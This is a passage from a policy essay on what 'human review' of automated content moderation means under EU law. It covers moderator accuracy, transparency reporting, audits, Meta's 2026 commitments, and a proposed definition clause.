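The work also encourages moderators to agree with the software. If 95 per cent of its flags are correct, they have good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. They cannot learn to recognise incorrect flags unless somebody later tells them which posts they misjudged. Züger and colleagues point out that rules on human involvement rarely take workload, stress and fatigue into account, and that people react differently to the same pressure. Giving moderators more time per post would probably help, but the platform would lose much of the benefit if it also judged them by how many posts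 they clear.

### When the software makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer

Older classifiers mostly scored a post in isolation. A language model can read the caption, the replies and the platform's rules together, so it is no longer safe to assume that a hurried moderator understands context better. A fair comparison is difficult, though. If a platform measures its software against its moderators' past decisions, it records an error by the software every time the software is right and the moderator was wrong, so the software can never appear more accurate than the moderators. A fair comparison needs answers from specialists who read the posts' language and have enough time to judge them.

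Even without such a study, one can work out when a reviewer helps. Again, *a* is the share of flags that are correct, while *c* and *w* are the shares of correct and wrong flags that the reviewer confirms. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) > *a* × (1 − *c*).

The left side is the share of flags on lawful posts that the reviewer rightly rejects, and the right side is the share of flags on illegal posts that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose that the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong flags, which is much better than the Zurich participants would suggest. The more accurate the software, the less the reviewer can afford to get wrong:

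| Flags that are correct | Share of correct flags the reviewer can wrongly reject before review does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

The calculation gives wrongful deletions and missed illegal posts equal weight. Someone who considers a wrongful deletion twice as serious can double the percentages in the right-hand column, up to 100. But with very accurate software, even a careful reviewer who checks every flag may make the results worse.

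Reviewers can still reduce a platform's errors when the software is more accurate than they are overall, if they decide only the doubtful cases. Suppose that the software flags 100,000 posts. It rates 90,000 of them as high confidence and is wrong about 1 per cent of those. It rates the other 10,000 as low confidence and is wrong about 40 per cent. On its own it makes 4,900 mistakes. A reviewer who misjudges one post in ten would make 10,000 mistakes if they decided every case. But if the reviewer decides only the 10,000 low-confidence cases, the total falls to 1,900. The yellow light in the German banks works this way, and Züger and colleagues recommend the design for other complex decisions.

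Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers works only if the software can detect uncertainty. A hash-matching tool can correctly identify a copy of the Syrian war footage without flagging any uncertainty, even when a human rights group has posted it. Someone has to decide in advance that a person will review such matches.

Under the 2017 Communication's criterion, the case for human review depends on the type of post and on who the reviewer is. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the platform's reviewers across a whole category, high error rates no longer justify having them check every post in that category. The reference to context does not clearly change this. The Commission presumably mentioned context because machines misjudged it, and that reason also disappears if a model judges context better than a moderator with 15 seconds. If the platform instead hired reviewers who read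 Sudanese Arabic and gave them five minutes, they could do better than the software. The Commission did not specify in the Communication which kind of reviewer it meant.

### If the person serves another purpose

The DSA's appeal rule and Article 22 GDPR apply regardless of how often the software is wrong. If software became more accurate than reviewers, these rules would need a purpose other than correcting errors, such as dignity, justification or accountability.

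In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how people see decisions made with algorithms. At Delft University of Technology, they first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers. They then showed 223 online participants a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. Either software alone decided whether to send the owner a warning, or a civil servant evaluated the software's output and decided. The scenarios also varied the type of model and the source of its data.

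Participants rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent when a civil servant was involved. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so it remained below the midpoint even with a civil servant. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own. Participants who saw the decision-maker as more able and honest also considered the process fairer.

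Two earlier experiments that the paper cites found no significant difference in perceived fairness when a person merely supervised the software. The Delft result may differ because the civil servant in that scenario made the final decision. If so, a complainant would gain little from knowing that experts check a sample of the platform's decisions, and would gain more from a reviewer who reads the complaint and can restore the post.

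But the participants rated only a description, and the civil servant in it never decided a real case. They assumed that a person would make the process more competent, an assumption the Zurich experiment calls into question. The Zurich participants made the same assumption. When asked how often a human should stay in the loop for important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average.

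A platform can serve some of these other purposes without losing accuracy. An employee can explain a removal, listen to the user and pass on new facts without having the final say. Letting that employee overrule more accurate software would respect the user's wish for a human decision, but it would also produce more mistakes. Some of those mistakes would harm other people, such as someone whose harasser persuades a sympathetic reviewer to restore a threat.

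## Who fills in the meaning: legislators, regulators, courts and platforms

A moderator who has five minutes and reads the right dialect may correct the software, but one who has 15 seconds may make its results worse. Someone has to decide which kind of reviewer a platform must provide. Legislators had the first chance to decide this, because EU acts usually include an article defining their main terms. The table covers five acts that call for human involvement.

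| Act | Wording | Stage | Competence the act requires | Defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" | Complaint | "Appropriately qualified", for the supervisors | No |
| Terrorist-content regulation, Article 5(3) | "human oversight and verification" | While the platform uses technical tools | None | No |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | "subject to human review" | Probably complaint | None | No |
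| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "human oversight" | While a high-risk system is in use | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | No, but Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | "human oversight" | While the software manages workers | Competence, training and authority | No, but overseers must be able to override decisions |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | "taken by a human being" | Before an account closes | None | No |
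| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | "human review" (heading only) | After a decision | Competence, training and authority, for the contact person | No |

Neither the AI Act nor the Copyright Directive defines human oversight, although the AI Act defines more than 60 other terms, including "AI literacy", and the Copyright Directive defines "text and data mining". The closest thing to a definition is in recital 27 of the AI Act, which repeats the Expert Group's view that people should be able to control and oversee a system appropriately. That describes the system more than the person, and it uses the word "oversee" to explain oversight.

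Legislators often leave terms open to interpretation on purpose. Courts manage with "diligent" and "timely" because those words have a long history in other areas of law. But "appropriately qualified staff" has very little history in content moderation, so its meaning depends heavily on whoever applies it first.

### What platforms must report about their reviewers

The European Commission has come closest to a definition in its templates for platforms' transparency reports, whose format the DSA lets it prescribe. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the templates, which require a very large platform to report how many moderators it employs, how many it hires through contractors, and how many have "sufficient linguistic expertise" in each official EU language. The Commission defined sufficient expertise as at least level B2 on the Common European Framework of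 Reference, the fourth of six levels.

Someone at B2 can follow the main ideas of a complex text. That is enough for most complaints, but a moderator with B2 Portuguese could easily mistake the Lisbon performer's greeting for a real insult. The level is also only a rule for counting moderators, who are not required to reach it.

The counts can also make a platform look better staffed than it is. A moderator who speaks German, French and English is counted once under each language, so 100 such people appear as 100 moderators under each. A regulator can see from the total that there are only 100 of them, but not how much time they spend on posts in French.

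Platforms describe their moderators' qualifications, training and support in free text of up to 5,000 characters per field. They must include staff members' level on the European Qualifications Framework, which ranks formal education by level, not subject, so bachelor's degrees in chemistry and Arabic are both level 6.

The European Commission requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision (the share of removed items that the tool was right to remove) and recall (the share of violating items that the tool catches) of their automated tools. Platforms "may" add information on the accuracy of human reviewers, so they can leave out the error rate of the people who are supposed to correct the software.

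The table on complaints also has no field for whether a person took part. It covers how many decisions the platform upheld or reversed and the median time from complaint to reply. A median of 30 hours could include five minutes of human attention or none.

The templates also use "solely" in two ways. In the table on moderation at a platform's own initiative, one column's heading refers to measures taken after "detection with solely automated means", while its instruction refers to measures taken "solely using automated means". If software finds a post and a person decides to remove it, the removal belongs in the column according to the heading but not according to the instruction. Another table has one count for measures "solely processed by automated means" and one for measures "not processed by automated means". A removal in which a moderator confirms an automated flag does not clearly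 fit either count.

### Labels in the public database

Online platforms also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. Each entry labels the decision as "fully", "partially" or "not" automated. In a sample entry in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, a trusted flagger reported the content, software played no part in detecting it, and the decision is labelled partially automated.

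The label "partially" can cover both a moderator who confirms a flag in three seconds and a lawyer who studies a post for an hour using translation software. It is least informative for the decisions where the quality of human involvement matters most.

The "fully" in "fully automated" is not much clearer. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million entries submitted by the eight largest social media platforms in the EU during the database's first 100 days. The guidance for platforms described a fully automated decision as one with no human intervention in the decision process, but the researchers found no definition of that process. If the process includes people setting the software's thresholds, no decision is fully automated.

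According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but labelled none of their actions in the database as fully automated. Meta may have changed its practice since, but the mismatch shows that a company could describe its moderation to the same regulator in two incompatible ways. Nobody could prove either description wrong without knowing what "fully" meant.

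According to a European Commission summary stored in September 2026, 367 platforms submitted about 3.8 billion statements over six months, and 43 per cent of the decisions were fully automated. The percentage is a poor guide to automation on social media because Google Shopping supplies the large majority of the statements, nearly all of them about product listings, as Maynard found in *DSA statements of reasons*. If Google Shopping's share were 70 per cent, the same overall rate of 43 per cent could mean a rate of about 27 per cent for all other platforms, if Google Shopping labelled half of its decisions fully automated, or about 73 per cent, if it labelled 30 per cent that way.

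*Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the format of these statements against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve. An entry names the platform but not the role or body that decided, and readers can't tell from the entry alone how the platform reached its decision. The paper points out that the database exists for transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. That is a good reason not to name a moderator, but a code for "frontline moderator" or "legal specialist" would record the role without identifying anyone.

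### Guidelines, standards and codes of conduct

The Commission can also issue guidelines, and is revising those on elections (*Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). Article 20 does not provide for guidelines on appeals, but the Commission can publish non-binding advice without a special power to do so, as it did in 2017. The most detailed official guidance on when a reviewer's involvement is meaningful currently comes from the data protection authorities in the EDPB, and it concerns the GDPR.

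Under Article 44 DSA, the Commission promotes voluntary technical standards on subjects such as submitting notices and auditing platforms. The article's list of subjects is open-ended but does not mention human review. The unfinished European standard on human oversight is for high-risk systems under the AI Act, so it will not bind ordinary moderation software, although a platform could borrow from it.

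Codes of conduct can be more specific because they deal with one kind of content. In the EU's 2016 code on hate speech, companies promised to have "dedicated teams" review notices and to assess most of them within 24 hours. The Commission then measured speed and removal rates. Speed is much easier to measure than whether a team understands what it reads, and the Commission's later work also favours what can be counted.

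### What an auditor can test

Every very large platform must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the DSA at least once a year. The audit covers Article 20, so the auditor needs some idea of what "appropriately qualified" means. The Commission's audit rules (Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436) require the platform to first give the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance.

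Suppose a platform's benchmark is that staff take a two-day course and score 80 per cent in a test on the platform's rules. The auditor can inspect the training records, check that staff passed and truthfully report that the platform meets its benchmark. This does not establish whether two days of training prepare someone to judge Slovak satire, and an accounting firm has no particular expertise in assessing that.

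An auditor may reject a benchmark as too weak and give a negative opinion. The platform then has a month to set out what it will change or justify changing nothing. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants a stricter standard than the client's has no official definition to cite, so two platforms with very different reviewers could both pass.

### National regulators and the courts

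National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, supervise smaller platforms. They can also enforce Article 20 against a very large platform based in their country if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. Unlike the Lisbon performer, a coordinator can demand internal documents, and so could find out who decided the performer's complaint, what training that person had and how long the review took.

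Complaints to a coordinator can also start or strengthen a larger case. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán referred dozens of users' complaints to the Commission's investigation of Meta, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

Courts can settle what the words mean, but only once somebody brings a suitable case. A user who suspects that software rejected a complaint would have to sue over a single post without knowing who or what made the decision. In the Amsterdam case against Uber, the court expected the company to prove that its reviewers had real influence, which suggests one way round the problem. A court that did the same under Article 20(6) would force platforms to keep better records, even if it never defined what qualifications staff need.

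### Out-of-court bodies

The out-of-court bodies under Article 21 DSA could improve platforms' internal review without defining it, by making mistakes expensive.

A laboratory experiment supports that idea. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes how Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a game in 2018 and 2019 and added an outside dispute body. Players in the platform's role made more accurate decisions when the body existed. The body's rulings were binding. Complainants paid a fee high enough to matter, and the platform refunded it and paid the body only if the complaint succeeded.

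The DSA has neither feature. All eleven certified bodies are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. A platform that hires better reviewers therefore saves money only if fewer users take their disputes to these bodies.

Sullivan and colleagues think the arrangement rewards quantity over quality. They attribute the lack of user fees to competition, since users choose the body and will avoid one that charges. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of five euros but never collected it, and an Italian body dropped its fee of ten. The three write from their work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms, and platforms pay for the disputes. Their point about incentives is still good, but even a small fee would put off many people who have lost a single comment. Hungary's regulator abolished its fee of about ten euros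 in March 2026 to remove a barrier to access.

In November 2026 the Commission published an external study of the system. According to the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, it examined five problem areas:

- which decisions the bodies may review
- how platforms and bodies exchange information about a case
- how platforms tell users that the bodies exist
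- fees
- whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions.

The exchange of information is the most relevant to human review. If platforms had to send a body the reviewer's reasons along with the post, the body could see whether anyone had considered the context. Over many cases, it could also tell which platforms' reviewers rarely did.

### Meta's commitments of November 2026

The Commission's strongest power is enforcement, and its case against Meta directly concerned the appeal system. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Officials spoke of "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms and said that people whose Facebook pages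 Meta had blocked found it very hard to appeal, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. Meta denied breaking the law.

A company under investigation can offer commitments under Article 71 DSA, as TikTok had done over its advertising archive (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency*). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments binding. The Brussels Times lists the main changes:

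- Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, where they previously needed 11 to 20.
- Meta will fill in the web address and a signed-in user's name, and users can pick a common category of illegal content instead of giving a legal explanation.
- Meta will remove emotionally manipulative language, such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.
- Users who appeal a moderation decision will have a text box to explain why and can attach up to three files.

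Neither this list nor the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* mentions human reviewers or specifies who reads the text box, what they must know or how long they should take.

The changes could still help reviewers. Until now, Facebook's appeal reviewers had to judge a post again without the user's side of the story. The Lisbon performer will be able to explain that the insult was a greeting and attach a message from the friend. With that information, a reviewer who knows nothing about drag could decide correctly, so better forms partly make up for missing expertise.

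But reading the explanations takes time. To use invented figures, if users file a million appeals in three months and each explanation takes two minutes to read, Meta would need about 33,000 extra hours, or 93 full-time reviewers at the 360 hours a quarter assumed earlier. The published commitments do not require extra staff, and Meta could instead have a language model summarise the explanation or propose an answer. Article 20(6) still applies to whatever Meta does, but its meaning is uncertain.

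Critics raised this point within days. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough for people who have wrongly lost their accounts. She suggests that automation may be part of the cause, apparently in complaint handling as well as moderation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, told her that the organisation had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who examines the new evidence and what part automation plays, and the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

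The reports come from people who sought out a campaign group, so they cannot show how often Meta wrongly suspends accounts. But Dimitratou's question about who examines the evidence does not depend on that frequency, and the commitments made public so far do not answer it.

The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. It currently has none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint channels. The rest of the investigation covers issues such as deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

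There are good reasons to accept commitments. Users get a better form by the end of March 2027, whereas a fine could have led to years of litigation. The Commission can also check the result easily by counting clicks. The drawback is that the settlement put off any court ruling on Article 20. A decision finding a breach would have required the Commission to interpret the article, and Meta could have challenged that interpretation in court. Depending on the breach, the judges might then have had to decide what the article requires of the people who hear appeals.

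### How platforms decide by default

While the public bodies leave the meaning of human review open, platforms settle it every day through their budgets. If 50 reviewers each work 120 hours a month, they have 6,000 hours between them. A platform that sends them 400,000 posts in that month gives them 54 seconds for each. If it wants them to spend five minutes on each post, it can send only 72,000, and the other 328,000 must be decided by software or left online. A manager can make this change by moving the software's confidence threshold, and the platform's terms could promise "human review" both before and after.

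Meta's own documents show how much a company can settle this way. In the case of the Pakistani speech, Meta described its "at-scale" reviewers as distinct from its policy and subject specialists, and it had decided which accounts deserved the specialists' attention. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would require much higher confidence before its systems took content down, and that more removals would need several reviewers to agree. Meta had also begun to use language models for a second opinion on some content before acting.

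Some of these changes probably protect lawful speech better than anything in Article 20. Two reviewers who must agree will make fewer wrongful removals than one, but will also leave more illegal posts online. However, Kaplan gave no figure for the confidence threshold. Meta did not need a regulator's approval for the changes, and would not need it to lower the threshold again.

The best argument for leaving such choices to platforms is that their services differ. A shopping site that removes listings for unsafe phone chargers needs people who understand product safety, and a video platform needs people who can recognise parody. Companies also know where their software fails, and they can change a training course in a week, while EU legislators took almost two years to agree on the DSA.

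The objection is that the regulated company defines its own duty. It decides who is qualified, describes that choice in its terms and reports, and supplies the benchmark its auditor uses. It also pays for every extra minute of review, while the user bears most of the harm from a mistake. A platform that spends more on reviewers than its competitors gets little credit, because the published figures do not show whose reviewers are more accurate.

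The differences between services justify letting platforms choose how they reach a good result, but not letting each platform decide what counts as one. A food company may choose how to clean its machines, but it does not set the permitted level of salmonella. No public body has set an equivalent limit for human review, and the Commission has not even required platforms to publish the corresponding measurement.

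### The evaluation of the DSA

The Commission can now look at the problem in its evaluation of the DSA, for which it opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026 and which it aims to complete by November 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, the evaluation will cover specific provisions, including those on reporting content, internal complaint handling and out-of-court disputes. An earlier review, described in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), covered only how the Commission designates very large platforms and how the DSA interacts with other laws.

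The announcement does not mention human review or staff qualifications, but both are part of complaint handling, and anyone may raise them. Users, platforms, researchers, national authorities and out-of-court bodies can respond until 22 January 2027. Changing Article 20 would require new legislation, even if the evaluation is critical.

The call closes before anyone can report on how Meta's new appeal forms work, because Meta has until the end of March to introduce them. It also closes before platforms' reports for the second half of 2026 are due at the end of February. The Commission plans targeted consultations, which could take in this later evidence, but the reports will still omit data on human reviewers' accuracy unless platforms choose to include it.

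## Proposals for a definition, and the case for having none

Anyone who responds to the Commission's evaluation of the DSA can propose a definition of human review. Legal scholars have already suggested several ways to write one, though most were considering AI in general rather than content moderation. They disagree about whether to define the words, the reviewer's role, the whole process around the reviewer, or the quality of the resulting decision.

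### Shared definitions

In their Verfassungsblog article, Schwemer and Koivisto suggest that EU legislators could consolidate the provisions on human involvement in the AI Act, the DSA and the GDPR. This could produce clearer definitions of human oversight, intervention and review, which sector-specific laws could then use. They saw an opportunity in the Omnibus packages, which reopen several digital laws at once. They point out that legislators could consolidate the provisions without first settling whether, when, where and how people should stay involved.

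Consistent wording would remove some confusion, such as whether "human intervention" comes before or after a decision. But a definition matters only where a law uses the defined term. Article 20(6) DSA requires "supervision" and does not mention review, oversight or intervention, so a definition of human review would apply only to the recital unless legislators also rewrote the article.

The question of purpose may also be hard to postpone. Crootof and colleagues cite a comparison which finds that human oversight serves dignity under data protection law, but is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights under the draft AI Act. An employee who listens to a user and then confirms a mistaken decision may do something for the user's dignity but nothing for accuracy. Legislators who have not chosen between these aims will struggle to agree on whether that employee "intervened".

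A drafter could instead ask the same few questions about each rule. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined the Commission's draft by asking what a person must oversee, when, and who that person is, and found gaps and unclear points. This method quickly exposes omissions, such as the terrorist-content regulation's failure to specify who the person is. It works less well on Article 20(6), which covers all three questions (decisions on complaints, before the platform issues them, qualified staff), because lawyers still disagree about whether a person must look at each complaint. A drafter would also have to ask what the person can see, how long they have and whether they can overrule the software.

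Enqvist also warns against relying too heavily on AI providers to build the means of oversight. This is a particular concern for platforms that build their own classifiers, because they have no outside customer to complain if the override button does not work.

### Regulating the system around the reviewer

Crootof and colleagues call their own definition of a human in the loop misleading because it covers only the person involved in one decision. In their example of a lift, no human has been in the loop since the operators left if the task is to move the lift up and down, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a legislator who thinks only about the deletion of a post will regulate the moderator and overlook the manager who set the classifier's threshold.

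They recommend that legislators first state the person's role, because the role determines what powers the person needs. For example, someone who only has to justify a decision needs to understand how the software reached it, but does not need the power to change it. Legislators who would rather not choose a role could require each company to declare one, scrutinize companies less if they defend their declaration well, and fine those that refuse to declare the role or misdescribe it.

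The next step is to regulate people and software together. Crootof and colleagues describe three American examples, which differ mainly in how much detail the regulator writes into binding rules. The last column of the table shows these examples adapted to moderation.

| Field | What the regulator does | Possible equivalent for platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Writes detailed binding rules: at most seven colours on a display, similar controls grouped together, timely feedback on what the automation did | A rule that the review screen shows the whole thread, and that moderators learn which posts they misjudged |
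| Nuclear reactors | Requires control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art human factor principles" and puts the detail in 563 pages of guidelines | A short duty in the DSA, with the detail in Commission guidelines |
| Medical devices | Requires makers of certain devices to test whether the intended users can use them effectively, and issues fairly general guidance | A test of the platform's own moderators before it introduces a new tool |

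The nuclear model probably suits moderation best, since the Commission could update guidelines without new legislation, and the test for medical devices would be useful to add. Rules as detailed as those for railways could improve the design of a moderator's screen, but nobody can write such rules for judging satire. Enforcement also differs, because regulators of reactors and medical devices can refuse permission before anyone uses the product, whereas a platform can introduce a new classifier without asking the Commission.

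Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation is harder to justify where failures do not kill people. They also think a human in the loop is sometimes not worth the effort, and that performance targets, audits or a duty to give reasons may do more good.

They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. It divided responsibility between the company that built a system and the organisation that used it, so nobody was responsible for the combination of person and machine. The final act is better in this respect because Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to appoint competent overseers and support them.

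A formal power to overrule an algorithm may achieve little if using it is risky. Many US states require doctors to consult a database, run by an algorithm, before they prescribe opioids. The company behind the risk score insists that doctors still make the decision, but Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. Moderators face a milder version of the same conflict when their employer warns them for disagreeing with the classifier too often.

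### Recognising different set-ups and avoiding a scapegoat

Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to issue guidance that distinguishes between their three set-ups. They think companies should aim for more than trivial monitoring, in which a person can only stop the software. They prefer involved interaction, in which the person and the software exchange several questions and answers. They also want the law to stop companies from using the person as a scapegoat.

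Chiodo and colleagues' main example is a fatal crash in March 2018 involving a self-driving Uber car. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when it detected a pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. It misclassified her for most of the remaining time and warned the Uber employee at the wheel 0.2 seconds before the collision. The employee was allegedly watching a phone. They write that criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, despite the faults in the software and the company's poor safety culture.

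They suggest learning from British asbestos litigation when nobody can tell which part of a system caused the harm. Judges divided liability among employers in proportion to the exposure each had caused, even though no one could prove whose asbestos had made the worker ill. The idea is fair but hard to apply to a wrongful removal. Asbestos exposure can be measured by its duration, but there is no common unit for comparing the contributions of a classifier's flag, a badly written rule and a moderator's click.

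Platforms may not need such a formula, because the DSA already places its duties on the company. The moderator's main risk is losing their job, which the Platform Work Directive's protection against dismissal would address more directly.

The preference for involved interaction makes sense for the Lyon nurse's post. Software could ask the moderator whether the caption mourns or praises, then whether the account has links to the militia, and reassess the post after each answer. This would waste time on obvious spam. A legal requirement to ask several questions would also be easy to evade, since a company can collect answers and ignore them. A regulator could check for this by running the same post through the system twice with opposite answers to see whether the outcome changes.

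### Standards already in the DSA

Vargas Penagos starts from words that are already binding. Under the DSA, platforms must enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, and must handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary way. He reads these six standards through human rights law, especially the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, to work out what human involvement they call for:

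- Diligence depends on a platform's size, type and resources. A company that builds its own classifier probably has to do more while training and testing it.
- Objectivity means deciding by established rules rather than personal opinion.
- Non-discrimination means treating similar cases alike and different cases differently. It calls for reviewers who can recognise bias and have the authority to reverse biased decisions.
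- Timeliness allows more time for complex cases, but news can lose its value in a short delay.
- Non-arbitrariness requires clear limits on the reviewer's discretion and convincing reasons for the result.
- Proportionality makes a qualified person more important as the penalty becomes more severe, for example when a platform closes an account.

This approach has the advantage that a court could use it without waiting for new legislation. The Lisbon performer, for instance, could argue that a platform discriminates if it treats a friendly greeting between drag queens like an insult from a stranger.

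But the standards mostly concern the quality of a decision and barely address whether a person makes it. Software that decided complaints promptly, accurately and with convincing reasons could meet most of them. If human reviewers were slower and made more mistakes, the diligence standard might even be a reason not to use them, and only Article 20(6) would still require their involvement. The case law also mostly concerns states and courts, which can hear arguments and write judgments, so someone would still have to decide what "convincing reasons" means for a moderator who has five minutes to decide a complaint.

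### Reasons to leave the phrase undefined

Reddit depends heavily on volunteer moderators, while Facebook relies on employees and contractors. Reddit's volunteers use a fairly simple rule-based tool called Automoderator, which saves them work but requires some technical skill and makes mistakes they have to correct. A definition written for Facebook's paid, formally trained moderators could make Reddit's communities impossible to run.

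This is a good reason not to prescribe one organisational model, but a definition can describe what a reviewer must be able to do and leave open who employs them. The AI Act's requirements of competence, training, authority and support are general enough to cover staff in a personnel department as well as the judges discussed in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, who check the output of a decision support system.

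Detailed rules also become outdated. For example, requiring a person to assess every post whose meaning depends on context makes less sense now that language models can read a whole thread. Legislators could reduce this problem by putting a rule's purpose in the law and its figures in guidelines. But the guidelines might be delayed, like the standard on human oversight under the AI Act, which is still unfinished.

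The most practical worry about a definition is that companies would turn it into a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible items: overseers have been told that people tend to trust software too much, they have received adequate training, and there is a stop button. A platform could meet all three requirements while giving its moderators only 15 seconds per post.

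The alternative is to measure whether overseers notice and correct errors. *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the draft AI Act, also recommended empirical tests of whether human oversight prevents harm. Langer and colleagues caution that such studies are expensive, need expertise in psychology and may not transfer from one setting to another. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. A later version of their paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, also raises the question of when to update the tests. For a platform, an obvious time would be when it introduces a new classifier or hires a new moderation contractor.

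Leaving the phrase undefined can also lead to empty compliance. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any set-up could count as compliant, and a company can justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. Small companies, by contrast, struggle to know whether they have done enough, because they cannot afford specialists to advise them.

### Whether people deserve the preference

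Koivisto's objection is more fundamental. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in Universiteit Leiden's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026), she discussed the "new humans" in European technology regulation, who are abstract entities rather than natural persons or civil servants. A civil servant's authority comes from training, appointment and the rules of the office, but Koivisto argues that these new humans seem to have authority simply because they are not machines.

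She and Schwemer call the underlying assumption naive human exceptionalism. They write in Verfassungsblog that people may trust human decision-makers because their faults are familiar, and that this trust can protect bad practices while well-designed automation goes unused. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone but gives nobody the right to refuse a decision by a tired or prejudiced official.

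One reply is that the law does not trust human decision-makers blindly. Officials and judges must give reasons for their decisions and follow rules against bias, and people can appeal. Moderators work under far fewer such controls, so the objection is stronger for platforms than for courts. The objection also applies at least as strongly to leaving the term undefined, since a "human" with no stated competence, time or powers is the abstract figure Koivisto describes.

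Researchers can test whether reviewers are more accurate than software, but the results cannot settle whether a person who loses an account deserves to be heard by another person. Many people believe so, and participants in the Delft experiment thought better of a process that involved a civil servant. Legislators may reasonably take this evidence of people's preferences into account, but it does not prove that human decisions are better.

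### A specimen clause

A definition that drew on these proposals could provide that a platform offers "human review" of a moderation decision only if a natural person examines it under the following conditions:

| Variable | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The reviewer corrects mistakes about the facts, the context, the law or the platform's terms, and gives the user reasons. |
| Stage | The review takes place before the platform terminates an account and before it decides any complaint. One review may cover identical posts if their context makes no difference. |
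| Competence | The reviewer reads the language of the post, knows the rule in question and can consult a specialist. |
| Information | The reviewer sees the whole post, the surrounding conversation and the user's explanation, and records a first opinion before seeing the software's recommendation. |
| Time | The platform allows enough time to examine this material and sets no target that prevents it. |
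| Power to overrule | The reviewer can reverse the decision, and the platform does not penalise reasonable disagreement with the software. |
| Evidence of effect | Every year the platform tests its reviewers on cases that independent specialists have decided, compares them with the software alone and publishes the results. |

The clause requires a person to be involved in each complaint. To check the reviewers, it uses the expert sampling that Griffin and Stallman favour. The protection in the sixth row is there because overseers may have harmful incentives as well as too little competence (Laux 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*).

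"Enough time" is nearly as vague as "appropriately qualified", so guidelines would have to be more specific. They could set a minimum review time equal to the length of the clip plus the time needed to read the text at 240 words per minute, a normal reading speed. A two-minute video with a 480-word thread would then need at least four minutes, not counting time to think about it.

The annual test would be the most expensive part. A platform needs about 385 lawful posts (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²) to estimate how often reviewers confirm a wrong flag, to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. It needs another 385 rule-breaking posts to estimate how often they reject a correct flag. For 24 official languages, that makes 18,480 posts. If specialists spend 20 minutes on each and reviewers five, the test takes 7,700 hours. That would occupy about 21 people for three months, at six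 hours a day for 60 working days. A very large platform could manage this, but smaller ones would need a lighter version, perhaps using a shared set of test cases lent by a regulator.

### The clause applied to three decisions

Suppose software deletes 300,000 copies of a spam comment advertising a fake investment, and 2,000 of the accounts that posted it complain. The clause does not require a person to be involved in the deletions. A reviewer can read the comment once, confirm that it is a scam and reject all 2,000 complaints within minutes.

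This works only if the comments are identical, so spammers can defeat it by varying their wording. Reviewing 100,000 separate complaints at 30 seconds each would take 833 hours. Article 23 DSA requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them, but a spammer can open new accounts.

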